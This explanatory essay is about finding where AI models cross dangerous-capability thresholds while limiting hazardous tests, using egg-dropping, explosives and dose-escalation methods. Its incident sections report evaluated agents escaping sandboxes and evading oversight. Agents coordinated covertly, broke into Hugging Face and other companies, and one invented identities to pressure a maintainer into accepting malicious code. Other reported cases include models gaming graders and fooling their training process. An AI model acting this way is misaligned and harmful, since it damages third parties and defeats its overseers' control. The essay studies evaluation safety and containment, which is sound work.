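# Finding Where AI Models Become Dangerous While Limiting Hazardous Tests

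## Dangerous capabilities as a boundary to be located

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, or help a person do it, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or producing a pathogen. Alignment evaluations instead test whether a system behaves as its developers and users intend. A model that does what its users intend can still be dangerous if a criminal uses it, while one that doesn't may be too weak to hurt anybody. Not every impressive skill is dangerous. According to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a skill becomes dangerous when it weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm.

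The simplest of the varied tests is a list of questions. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google had specialists judge an early Gemini model's answers to 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Other tests compare people who have the model with people who do not. CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI had no significant effect on completing the multistage work itself. An evaluator who had run only the first of these two studies would have reached a very different conclusion from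 one who had run only the second.

Developers test their own models before release. OpenAI supplements its automated tests with attacks by human experts and, for some models, costly evaluations by third parties. Governments have also set up testing bodies, including the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The UK institute reported in May 2026 that the length of cyber tasks frontier models can complete unaided had been doubling every few months.

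### Thresholds in words

The results matter because companies have tied consequences to them. A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer lists the capabilities it worries about and the protections a model needs once it has those capabilities. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which those protections are required.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 of July, contains four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. There is no threshold for cyberattacks. The lower of the two weapons thresholds covers systems that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them with catastrophic results. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s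 RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the first version to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level. The policy now uses the thresholds to organise recommendations for the whole industry, and separately lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of capability. "High" capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and "Critical" capability could open unprecedented new ones. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention. The second is to plan and carry out a novel attack on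 a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. These definitions come from the framework's second version, of April 2025, and OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Google DeepMind has its own Frontier Safety Framework. Vaccaro and colleagues quote a commitment by Google to track whether models assist with "high impact cyber attacks".

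None of these thresholds is a number that a test could measure. They don't specify how much help counts as "significantly" or how many systems count as "many". Anthropic comes closest to figures with its threshold for automated research, which is met if models could replace the company's entire research and engineering staff at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI research by AI doubles the pace of progress. But Anthropic calls that threshold "difficult to operationalize", and says that for its thresholds in general, it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed them.

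In practice, somebody has to choose a task, a scoring method and a cut-off. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company sets performance levels in advance on tests that approximate the risk. Low scores on some of these tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but high scores do not establish that it has. Turning a threshold's written definition into a cut-off requires a judgement about the world that statistics cannot supply. Everything that follows takes the cut-off as given, so even the best search will give poor results if the cut-off is badly chosen.

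### From a threshold to a function

Once there is a cut-off, the problem has a shape that statisticians and engineers know well.

Let *x* stand for the **conditions** of a test, meaning whatever the evaluator can vary. These include the model version, the computing power used to train it, the tools it has, the time allowed and the difficulty of the task. They also include the effort put into elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and further training that evaluators use to bring out a model's full ability. Vaccaro and colleagues add the user's familiarity with the model and the chance to learn from repeated interaction.

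The **capability function** *f*(*x*) gives how well the system performs the dangerous task under conditions *x*. It might be the share of attempts that succeed, or the ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues propose, which is the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people without it. The **threshold** *h* is the value at or above which performance counts as dangerous. For their ratio, Vaccaro and colleagues give 5 as an example of the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. The **dangerous region** is the set of conditions where *f*(*x*) ≥ *h*. The **safe region** is the set where *f*(*x*) < *h*, so "safe" means only that performance is below the threshold. The **boundary** lies between the two regions.

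An example with invented numbers makes this concrete. One model attempts one cyber task, breaking into a practice server. The evaluator can vary the time allowed and the tools, and has set *h* at 50% of attempts. These are the model's true success rates:

| Time allowed | No tools | Command line | Command line and security tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 0% | 4% | 10% |
| 1 hour | 2% | 15% | 38% |
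| 4 hours | 3% | 36% | **64%** |
| 16 hours | 3% | **58%** | **81%** |

Three of the twelve conditions, in bold, are dangerous. Without tools, the model stays below the threshold however long it tries. With a command line, it passes the threshold between four and sixteen hours, and with security tools, between one and four. The boundary depends on both tools and time, so a statement such as "dangerous after four hours" is wrong for two of the three columns.

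The evaluator starts with an empty table. Filling it with 20 attempts per condition takes 240 attempts, of which 60 are **crossings**, tests run at conditions inside the dangerous region. Crossings make up a larger share of the hours than of the attempts. If every attempt uses its full time, the model works for 1,275 hours, 720 of them in the dangerous region, because the dangerous conditions combine good tools with long runs.

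### Three questions that sound like one

"Is this model dangerous?" can mean at least three things, and they call for different tests.

Repeated attempts under one fixed setup will show whether the model is dangerous in that setup, but they measure only a single value of *f*, so the result depends on which setup the evaluator chose. An evaluator who gave the model above a command line and four hours would measure about 36% and could truthfully report a result below the threshold, even though three neighboring conditions in the table are dangerous. For this reason, OpenAI treats a one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as a lower bound on what may emerge in use.

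A different question is under which conditions the model becomes dangerous, and the answer is a region of conditions. The frameworks' wording suggests this, because a model "can" do something if it does so under some reachable conditions. When OpenAI concluded that its model Astra met the Critical threshold, it said that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws "with the right tools and access", and it noted that its published exploit-development results reflected a special access programme and not the default configuration. One good demonstration is enough to support a claim of that kind, but it does not show where the boundary lies. A company needs to know that to decide which users get which tools, or how long a model may run unattended.

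The remaining question is where in a series of models danger begins, so the condition that varies is now the model version or the compute behind it. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports two scores from such a series. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. If the threshold were 50%, the boundary would fall between these two releases, three months apart. But OpenAI attributed the recent gains particularly to models working on their own for longer, so both the model's ability and the length of the run may have changed, and the scores alone are not enough to separate their effects.

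Anthropic once had rules for conducting this search across a series of models. Its 2024 policy called for a comprehensive assessment at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which combines growth in computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency. This set the spacing between tests. An earlier version had called for a sixfold buffer before a threshold, as a distance to keep from the boundary, but Anthropic later dropped it. In its policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) records that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence and that it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. This judgment depends on *f* being fairly smooth, because if *f* can jump between tests, the last model's safety is weak evidence of how far away the boundary is.

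The dates on which companies announce that a model has reached a threshold do not locate the boundary either, because companies sometimes treat a model as over the line while the evidence is still unclear. On August 7, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. By September 1 it had concluded that Astra was. The evidence also tends to be less clear near the boundary. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming increasingly difficult and took more subjective assessment than it would like. Some of that difficulty may come from the tests themselves, but it is also expected near any boundary, because the gap between *f*(*x*) and *h* shrinks while the measurement error does not.

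### Missed dangers and false alarms

An evaluator who sorts conditions into dangerous and safe can make two kinds of error. A **missed danger**, or false negative, is a dangerous condition classified as safe. A **false alarm**, or false positive, is a safe condition classified as dangerous. Vaccaro and colleagues use the terms this way and argue that overlooking a model that enables a malicious user to cross a catastrophic threshold is worse than a false alarm.

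Many statistical papers use "false positive" and "false negative" the other way round. When the aim is to estimate the *safe* region, "safe" is the positive finding, so wrongly calling a dangerous condition safe is a false positive. A reader who applies such a paper's guarantee of "few false positives" without checking the definition may mistake which error it limits, or think they lack a protection that they have.

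Both errors can come from chance alone. Suppose the evaluator calls a condition dangerous when at least 10 of 20 attempts succeed. At sixteen hours with a command line, where the true success rate is 58%, about 17% of such tests will produce fewer than 10 successes, and the evaluator will miss the danger. At four hours, where the true rate is 36%, about 14% of tests will produce 10 or more successes, which is a false alarm. More attempts would reduce both figures, but each one at sixteen hours is another crossing. More attempts at four hours also won't reveal the danger at sixteen if evaluators assume the four-hour result carries over and never test the longer condition.

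Still, results carry over between conditions to some extent, which could reduce the number of tests needed. If more time and better tools never make the model worse, then a model that succeeds in four hours with security tools will also succeed in sixteen hours with the same tools. Somebody who already knew the table could therefore establish the whole boundary from five conditions. Three are just on the safe side (sixteen hours without tools, four hours with a command line, and one hour with security tools), and two are just on the dangerous side (sixteen hours with a command line and four hours with security tools). At 20 attempts each, that is 100 attempts instead of 240. Crossings fall much less, from 60 to 40, because locating the boundary requires some tests on the dangerous side.

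A real evaluator has no such table and must choose each test knowing only the results so far. Can they find the boundary with few tests and few crossings?

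## When a test itself does harm

Limiting the number of crossings matters only if crossings do harm. On the practice server they do none, because the evaluator can reset it. But in the summer of 2026, three AI developers and a government institute disclosed that models in real tests had attacked systems outside the test or tried to deceive people outside it.

### Crossings and exposure

Whether a test is a crossing depends on the model's true performance under the test's conditions, not on how a particular attempt turns out. At sixteen hours with a command line, the model in the earlier example succeeds 58% of the time, so all 20 attempts are crossings, including the eight or so that fail. At four hours it succeeds 36% of the time, so none of the attempts is a crossing, although about seven will end in a working break-in. The evaluator cannot be sure which tests are crossings while running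 them, because the purpose of the search is to find that out.

**Exposure** is the harm, or risk of harm, that crossings cause during testing. The number of crossings can be a poor measure of it. The 60 crossings in the example produce about 41 break-ins and almost no exposure, while a single crossing on a machine with an open internet connection may harm a company that has no part in the evaluation.

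Tests that stay below the danger threshold can also do harm. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes models that entered real companies' systems through weak passwords and similar basic lapses. An evaluator with a high threshold might not call that ability dangerous, in which case a limit on tests that cross the threshold would not prevent this kind of harm.

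### Text, actions and artefacts

Some tests produce hazardous text, such as workable instructions for a weapon, which can leak from a log or a published transcript. Even a description of a test can spread ideas. Auto-GPT was an early program that let a language model pursue tasks on its own. Its creator said he was inspired by a published account of tests by ARC Evals, the evaluation group later renamed METR. ARC Evals thought somebody would soon have built such a program anyway, and guessed that publishing more would reduce risk on balance. It still withheld complete transcripts because some of its reviewers had significant concerns.

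Actions are harder to undo. An agent, meaning a model that works through many steps with tools, may damage an outside system before anybody reads the log, and deleting the log would not repair the damage. In those early tests, a person approved every action the agent took while browsing the web, and experimenters played the victim in a phishing task. That is feasible for a few short runs, but Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that cyber evaluations now run many thousands of times.

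The third kind of harm comes from a dangerous artefact, such as a model trained specially for testing. Anthropic sometimes tests "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual safety training. It also deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. The resulting model attacked simulated companies and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building bioweapons. Another language model simulated every tool, so the attacks reached nobody. But the trained model still existed, and somebody had to guard or delete it.

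### Crossing by training

Further training can push a model over the threshold even if the developer never runs a dangerous test. Suppose the developer in the example skips the sixteen-hour runs because they seem too risky. The model's success rate with a command line is still 58%. Skipping the runs avoids the dozen or so break-ins that 20 attempts would have produced, but a user or someone who steals the model could still draw out the capability, and the developer knows less about what to protect.

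Limits on testing cannot replace decisions about training. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches Critical capability, regardless of any plans to release it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that frontier reinforcement learning runs continue only if they have structured safety documentation. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success.

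When training pushes a model past a danger threshold, developers can sometimes undo the change. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on its Mythos Preview model after seeing signs that the model was learning to fool its training process, and resumed from an earlier saved copy. Anthropic was responding to bad behaviour rather than a dangerous level of ability, but returning to an earlier copy would also remove a dangerous ability if the developer noticed it in time and deleted the later copies.

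Testing and training also overlap in practice. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, often with tools, and these attempts can reach external systems just as test attempts can.

### The Hugging Face incident

*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) provides the main evidence that measurement can do harm. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden answer. The test environment was meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got around its controls, exchanged messages through a shared internal service, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for solutions. An unreleased research model, comparable in scale to the public GPT-5.6 Sol, was responsible for most of this activity.

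OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards. It wanted to measure what the models could do so it could decide which protections they would need on release, and blocking filters would have hidden some of their ability. It later found that the ordinary ChatGPT product's instructions and software could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these tests more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also monitored models' written reasoning in many training runs, but had not extended that monitoring to these evaluations.

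The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. They also reached a customer of the cloud company Modal and a user's account on another service. They read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI. OpenAI reported no effect on its customers' data.

OpenAI was slow to notice. In late May, one of its teams saw agents reaching the internet. On June 27, a monitoring alert led staff to the agents' messages, but they decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that it had been attacked. OpenAI's own alert came on July 19, and the company linked it to the attack the next day. Kahn and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* that Hugging Face had already contained the intrusion by the time OpenAI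 made contact.

The test was only partly to blame. The agents first found ways onto the internet during training runs in May, and training had sometimes rewarded them for exploiting their surroundings, so a developer that never ran ExploitGym could have had the same trouble in its training clusters. But the test made matters worse. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. Many agents already had the hidden answer but carried on because they wrongly believed the grader required more. The intrusion demonstrated striking ability but did not raise the evaluation score.

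Most of these facts come from OpenAI itself. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, published a 91-page analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only July 7 to 13, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the warnings OpenAI missed in May and June.

OpenAI responded by locking away the research model, pausing reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and isolating risky work more strictly. It now requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluation. If staff receive an alert of the highest severity and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they should pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use. In August it applied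 its strictest rules to Astra, which it had decided to treat as possibly Critical.

### Open doors

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. In six of them, models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. According to the prompt, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration at Irregular, an outside company that runs cyber tests, had left the connection open. In the worst case, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. The earliest incidents dated from April. Neither of the first two organisations Anthropic managed to contact had noticed anything.

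In August, Meta told reporters about a similar case, in which a misconfiguration by Irregular gave a Meta model internet access and the model exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In a letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) identified the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and questioned how the company authorises tests with reduced safeguards. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had also broken into a real website during tests at Irregular. These cases are weaker evidence of a general pattern than three separate failures would be, because they involve the same contractor and the same kind of mistake.

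*Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to match what a human attacker could use. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. One agent invented several identities to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, and the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it noted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because somebody was vigilant.

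OpenAI's new precautions also failed once. On September 20, an agent in a training run found a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot, although it was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web. OpenAI's safety case had "assumed that the model could not access the live internet", according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company stopped the run, then halted all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, dates the pause from September 20 to October 1. Frontier training now has no live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

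Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again. Such pauses also hold back measurement, because nobody learns more about where models become dangerous while evaluations are on hold.

### Whether the fiftieth crossing matters

These incidents show that a test can do harm. But a limit on the number of crossings makes sense only if fifty crossings are worse than one, which the incidents do not show.

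For harm to outside systems, they usually are. Suppose each crossing has a small chance *p* of causing an incident, independently of the others. The chance of at least one incident in *n* crossings is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With two invented values of *p*, cutting the crossings from 60 to 40, as in the earlier example, would have this effect:

| Chance of an incident per crossing | 1 crossing | 40 crossings | 60 crossings |
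|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 33% | 45% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 4% | 6% |

Fewer crossings help in both rows, but making each crossing ten times safer helps far more than removing a third of them.

Real values of *p* are scarce. Anthropic's six runs in 141,006 are about one in 23,500, and AISI's ten in 122 are about one in 12. These figures are not strictly comparable, because Anthropic counted successful intrusions while AISI counted unsanctioned actions, most of which failed, and not all of the runs counted are crossings. Even so, a gap that wide suggests that a test's set-up can matter more than the number of runs.

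Runs may also not be independent, because later ones can build on what earlier ones leave behind. At OpenAI, agents passed on their discoveries through the shared service. Staff erased the messages when they rebuilt the service, but agents had a new message board within days. At AISI, one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and GPT-5.6 Sol picked up an access token that another developer's model had left in public. As a result, the tenth crossing can be more dangerous than the first. Evaluators can reduce this risk by wiping the environment between runs, but they can't do the same for the public internet.

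A count of crossings also gives a fifteen-minute run the same weight as a sixteen-hour run. Agents that used very large amounts of reasoning drove most of the Hugging Face incident, so hours spent in the dangerous region may measure exposure better than the number of attempts. In the earlier example, testers would watch the 720 dangerous hours more closely than the 60 crossings.

Other harms are complete at the first crossing. Once a working recipe has leaked, a second copy adds little harm. A model specially trained to be dangerous is a hazard from the day it exists, and running it a hundred more times in a sealed room does not create another one. In these cases, the evaluator's main decision is whether to cross at all, because fifty crossings carry nearly the same risk as one. After the first crossing, it makes sense to collect as much information as the test can give. This holds only for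 harm that has already happened. Further crossings still add risk if the next test could produce a different recipe, or if the first one has not leaked yet.

Some tests do almost no harm even when the model crosses the boundary into dangerous behaviour. If a model breaks into an isolated practice server, and the evaluator then deletes the output and resets the server, little is left that could cause harm. For tests like this, an evaluator should keep the total number of tests low and not worry much about which side of the boundary they fall on.

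### Would good containment be enough?

One could argue that evaluators should improve containment and stop counting how many tests cross into the dangerous region. If harm has no route out of a test, crossing does little damage, and avoiding it only loses information about the region, which makes a missed danger more likely. Anthropic comes close to this view when it calls tests without the usual safeguards "safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

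The incidents support this view more than they may seem to. Models had outside access by mistake at Irregular and by design at AISI, so neither case shows good containment failing. Anthropic checked recent internal evaluations run in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and found no case of a model breaking through to off-limits outside resources. Models did use various misconfigurations, but they did not compromise any outside system.

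OpenAI's July incident is harder to dismiss, because the company had tested and validated its sandbox and the agents still escaped through flaws that nobody had known about. In November it concluded that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Cyber tests are especially hard to contain because the ability they measure is also the ability to escape. This means *p* probably rises with *f*(*x*), which would make containment least reliable in the dangerous region, where it matters most. A test of written biology answers has less of this problem, because skill at biology does not by itself give a model network access.

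Monitoring is a second safeguard. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But it made that estimate after using lessons from the breach to improve its monitoring, and a new kind of incident may be harder to catch. Checking whether a model can escape its sandbox is sensible, but it also carries risk because it tests a dangerous ability. Anthropic now asks outside testers to run this check before an evaluation begins, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox.

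Containment can also change a test's result. AISI allowed internet access because real attackers have it. A model that cannot download tools may perform worse than it would in a criminal's hands, so a sealed test measures *f* under different conditions from those of a real attack. Evaluators may be able to supply the tools offline or substitute a harmless test. Otherwise, they have to choose between realism and isolation.

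For these reasons, containment weakens the case for limiting crossings but doesn't remove it. Containment lowers the chance that each crossing causes harm, and a limit lowers the number of crossings, so each makes up for some of the other's failures. A limit is most useful when the evaluator doesn't know how good the containment is. Evaluators can set a **crossing budget**, the number of crossings they are willing to accept in a single search. With a smaller budget, they have to approach the boundary more cautiously, which takes more tests on the safe side.

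## How many tests a limit on crossings costs

Suppose a developer has saved 100 copies of a model during training, numbered from earliest to latest, and wants to find the first dangerous one. Assume that each copy is at least as capable as the one before it, and that a single test always gives the right verdict. Real tests are messier, but these assumptions let us calculate exactly how many tests a limit on crossings requires.

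If crossings did no harm, the developer would test copy 50, then copy 25 or 75, and keep halving the range. Seven tests are always enough. But if even the first copy is dangerous, the search runs through copies 50, 25, 12, 6, 3 and 1, and all six tests are crossings. The developer could instead test the copies in order, starting with copy 1, and stop at the first dangerous result. That causes at most one crossing but may take 100 tests.

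### Eggs and floors

Mathematicians know the problem as the egg-dropping puzzle. In the original version, someone has two eggs and wants to know which floors of a 36-storey building an egg can fall from without breaking. Under the rules in *Two eggs any style* (Parks and Wills, 2022), the eggs are equally strong, a surviving egg can be dropped again, and an egg that breaks from one height would break from any greater height. Floors correspond to saved copies, broken eggs to crossings, and the number of eggs to the crossing budget.

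With two crossings allowed, the developer can start at copy 14. If it is dangerous, one crossing remains, so the developer tests copies 1 to 13 in order and needs at most 14 tests. If copy 14 is safe, 13 of the 14 tests remain, and the developer jumps 13 copies, to copy 27. Each later jump is one copy shorter, to copies 39, 50, 60, 69, 77, 84, 90, 95 and 99, so that after a first crossing the developer always has enough tests left to test the skipped copies in order.

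The same reasoning works for any budget. Let *L*(*n*, *k*) be the largest number of copies that *n* tests with at most *k* crossings can sort into safe and dangerous. If the first test is a crossing, the copies below it remain, with *n* − 1 tests and *k* − 1 crossings to sort them. If the first test is safe, the copies above it remain, with *n* − 1 tests and all *k* crossings. Counting the tested copy as well gives

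*L*(*n*, *k*) = *L*(*n* − 1, *k* − 1) + 1 + *L*(*n* − 1, *k*).

Parks and Wills reach the solution by counting. Write the results of a search as a string of *n* letters, S for safe and D for dangerous, and fill up any search that ends early with S. A string can contain at most *k* Ds. There are C(*n*, *i*) strings with exactly *i* Ds, where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* things from *n*. Each possible answer needs its own string, and 100 copies have 101 possible answers, because there may be no dangerous copy at all. Subtracting that extra answer leaves

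*L*(*n*, *k*) = C(*n*, 1) + C(*n*, 2) + … + C(*n*, *k*).

For two crossings and 14 tests, this is 14 + 91 = 105, which is enough for 100 copies. Thirteen tests would cover only 91 copies. The table gives the number of tests needed in the worst case, for 100 levels and for a scale a hundred times finer.

| Crossings allowed | Tests for 100 levels | Tests for 10,000 levels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 |
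| 2 | 14 | 141 |
| 3 | 9 | 40 |
| 4 | 8 | 23 |
| 5 | 7 | 18 |
| 6 | 7 | 16 |

Allowing a second crossing saves 86 tests out of 100, a third saves five more, and a fourth and fifth save one each. Allowing more than five saves nothing, because seven tests with two possible results each can separate at most 2⁷ = 128 answers, and six can separate only 64. A moderately strict limit therefore adds very few tests, but a limit of one crossing adds so many that an evaluator should have a good reason to choose it over a limit of two.

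The finer the scale, the more tests a strict limit on crossings adds. In *An O(log N) Time Algorithm for the Generalized Egg Dropping Problem*, Papadopoulos (2026) proves that for *N* levels and *k* allowed crossings, the number of tests stays within *k* of the *k*-th root of *N* × *k*!, as long as *k* is small enough for the limit to matter. Making the scale a hundred times finer therefore requires a hundred times as many tests if one crossing is allowed, but only about ten times as many if two are allowed.

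Prior knowledge can replace crossings. If the developer already knows that the first 80 copies are safe, searching the remaining 20 takes at most 20 tests with one crossing and at most six with two.

The limit on crossings also affects how far past the boundary a crossing can land. With one crossing allowed, the developer never tests anything beyond the first dangerous copy. In the 14-test plan, a crossing can land up to 13 copies past it, and with halving, up to 49. If more capable copies are harder to contain, two crossings just past the boundary may carry less risk than one far beyond it, but all crossings count equally in the puzzle.

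Some developers might prefer to limit consecutive crossings, for example by stopping for a review after two dangerous results in a row. Parks and Wills analyse the equivalent puzzle, in which the full supply of eggs is restored whenever an egg survives a drop. With two eggs and eight drops, this raises the tallest building that can be tested from 36 floors to 87. This kind of rule needs fewer tests, but it can lead to more crossings in total.

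### Why a budget of zero fails

With *k* = 0, the formula gives zero levels no matter how many tests the developer runs. A developer who must never cross can run only tests whose results are already certain to be safe, and so learns nothing from them.

If the developer takes some risk but happens never to cross the boundary, the tests show that the boundary lies above the highest copy tested, but not how far above. Only a dangerous result can set an upper limit on its location. The exception is a search that reaches the last copy and finds it safe, in which case there is no boundary to locate.

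Many cancer drug trials end this way. They are usually meant to find the highest dose that patients can tolerate, but Li, Zhou and Yan (2024) found in *Phase I clinical trial designs in oncology* that 48% of the dose-escalation trials in their sample, published from 2020 to 2022, never reached it. Those trials produced a lower limit on that dose, which may be all a drug developer needs if a smaller dose already works.

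To locate a boundary without crossing it, an evaluator needs other information, such as results from harmless tasks or a limit on how quickly capability can rise from one level to the next.

### Random results and explosives

In the puzzle, one test is enough to classify a level, but in the earlier cyber example, even 20 attempts at a dangerous condition could lead to the wrong conclusion. If the budget counts attempts, a budget of two would run out long before the evaluator had learned anything reliable about the first dangerous condition.

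Engineers who test explosives have dealt with random results for decades. They strike or rub a small sample with a set force and record whether it reacts. The probability of a reaction rises with the force, so it corresponds to the capability function.

The best-known procedure is the up-and-down test, also called the Bruceton test. The tester lowers the force by one step after a reaction and raises it by one step after no reaction. Most moves are upward at forces where fewer than half of samples react and downward where more than half do, so the tests gather around the force at which half react. NATO's standard for friction sensitivity uses 30 such trials, according to *Stop using limiting stimuli as a measure of sensitivities of energetic materials* (Christensen and Novik, 2026).

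Barry Neyer's 1994 test, described in *Gonogo* (Roediger, 2020), uses a computer to choose each force. The first phase continues until the results overlap, meaning that one sample has failed to react at a higher force than one at which another reacted. Without an overlap, the results fit a curve that jumps straight from 0% to 100%, so nobody can estimate how gradual the rise is. The next phase places each test where it should most reduce the combined uncertainty about the curve's midpoint and spread, which puts tests on both sides of the midpoint. In a simulated run of a newer procedure that shares this phase, 7 of the first 16 tests produced a reaction.

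Both procedures often cross into the dangerous region. Roughly half the tests fall there if the danger threshold is a 50% chance of reaction, and nearly all the tests around the midpoint do if it is 10%. Explosives engineers can accept this because the samples are tiny. In one standard impact test, the sample is about 40 cubic millimetres and is held between steel anvils, so a crossing does little harm. The same is true of a crossing on an isolated practice server.

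The tester can also aim for a lower force, at which a smaller share *p* of samples react. In the biased coin design, the tester still lowers the force by one step after a reaction, but after no reaction raises it only with probability *p*/(1 − *p*) and otherwise repeats it. To aim for the force at which 10% of samples react, the tester raises the force after one in nine non-reactions, on average. At that force, 10% of tests lead to a decrease and 90% × 1/9 = 10% lead to an increase, so the two balance.

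Christensen and Novik compared this design with a United Nations test on real samples of PETN, a common explosive. The UN test starts at the heaviest load and works down until six samples in a row fail to react. Its instructions let the operator choose the intermediate loads, so the researchers ran it two ways.

| Test | Trials | Reactions |
|---|---|---|
| UN test, default loads | 12 | 5 |
| UN test, all intermediate loads | 37 | 24 |
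| Biased coin aimed at 10%, large steps | 30 | 4 |
| Biased coin aimed at 10%, small steps | 50 | 12 |

The official cut-off would label the same material insensitive after one of the two UN runs and sensitive after the other. Using smaller steps from the dangerous side also caused almost five times as many reactions. An evaluator who starts with the strongest model and works downward would have the same problem.

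The biased coin runs produced far fewer reactions per trial, but they did not estimate the 10% load precisely. The 90% confidence intervals were about 23 to 62 newtons and about 19 to 62 newtons. Christensen and Novik recommend around 100 trials if the interval has to be trustworthy.

Part of the reason is that a test provides less information when nine in ten results are the same. If the response curve follows a normal distribution with a known spread, a test at the 10% level provides about 54% as much information about the curve's position as a test at the midpoint. Testing at the 10% level therefore takes nearly twice as many tests to reach the same precision, but it produces only a little over a third as many reactions.

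On the same assumptions, an evaluator with a threshold of 50% could estimate the boundary using only tests at the 10% level, none of which is a crossing. This is consistent with the rule about zero budgets because the assumed spread provides information that the tests don't. If the real curve rises more steeply than assumed, the boundary is closer than estimated.

### Three ways to escalate a dose

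Researchers running the first trials of a cancer drug can't treat crossings so lightly, because every test is done on a patient. They look for the maximum tolerated dose, the dose at which a chosen share of patients, usually between 20% and 33%, have severe side effects. Any patient given more than this is overdosed, whether or not side effects follow. In the terms used here, the dose is the condition, the chosen share is the threshold, and each overdosed patient is a crossing.

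Doctors can apply the **3+3 rule** without a computer. They give three patients the same dose. If none has severe side effects, they move up to the next dose. If one has them, they treat three more patients at the same dose and move up only if none of those three is affected. If two or more patients at a dose are affected, they stop escalating and use the dose below as the estimate. Some versions first require that six patients have received that lower dose. Li and colleagues found that 74% of recent trials used the 3+3 rule.

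If a dose harms a share *p* of patients, the rule moves past it with probability (1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)⁵. This is 17% for a dose that harms half of all patients. For a dose that harms one in ten, escalation still has a 9% chance of stopping there. The rule has no adjustable threshold, and statisticians disagree about the threshold it implies. *Stochastic Approximation and Modern Model-Based Designs for Dose-Finding Clinical Trials* (2010) reports that Barry Storer inferred a target of 33% from the rule, while *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics of various Phase I oncology designs* (Ananthakrishnan, Green and colleagues, 2016) puts it at about 20%.

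The **continual reassessment method** (CRM) starts from an assumed curve relating dose to the risk of side effects. After each patient or small group, a computer updates the curve using the results from every dose so far. The next patient receives the dose whose estimated risk is closest to the target, though trials usually forbid skipping untested doses. A result at one dose therefore changes the estimates for all the others, whereas the 3+3 rule uses only results from the current dose.

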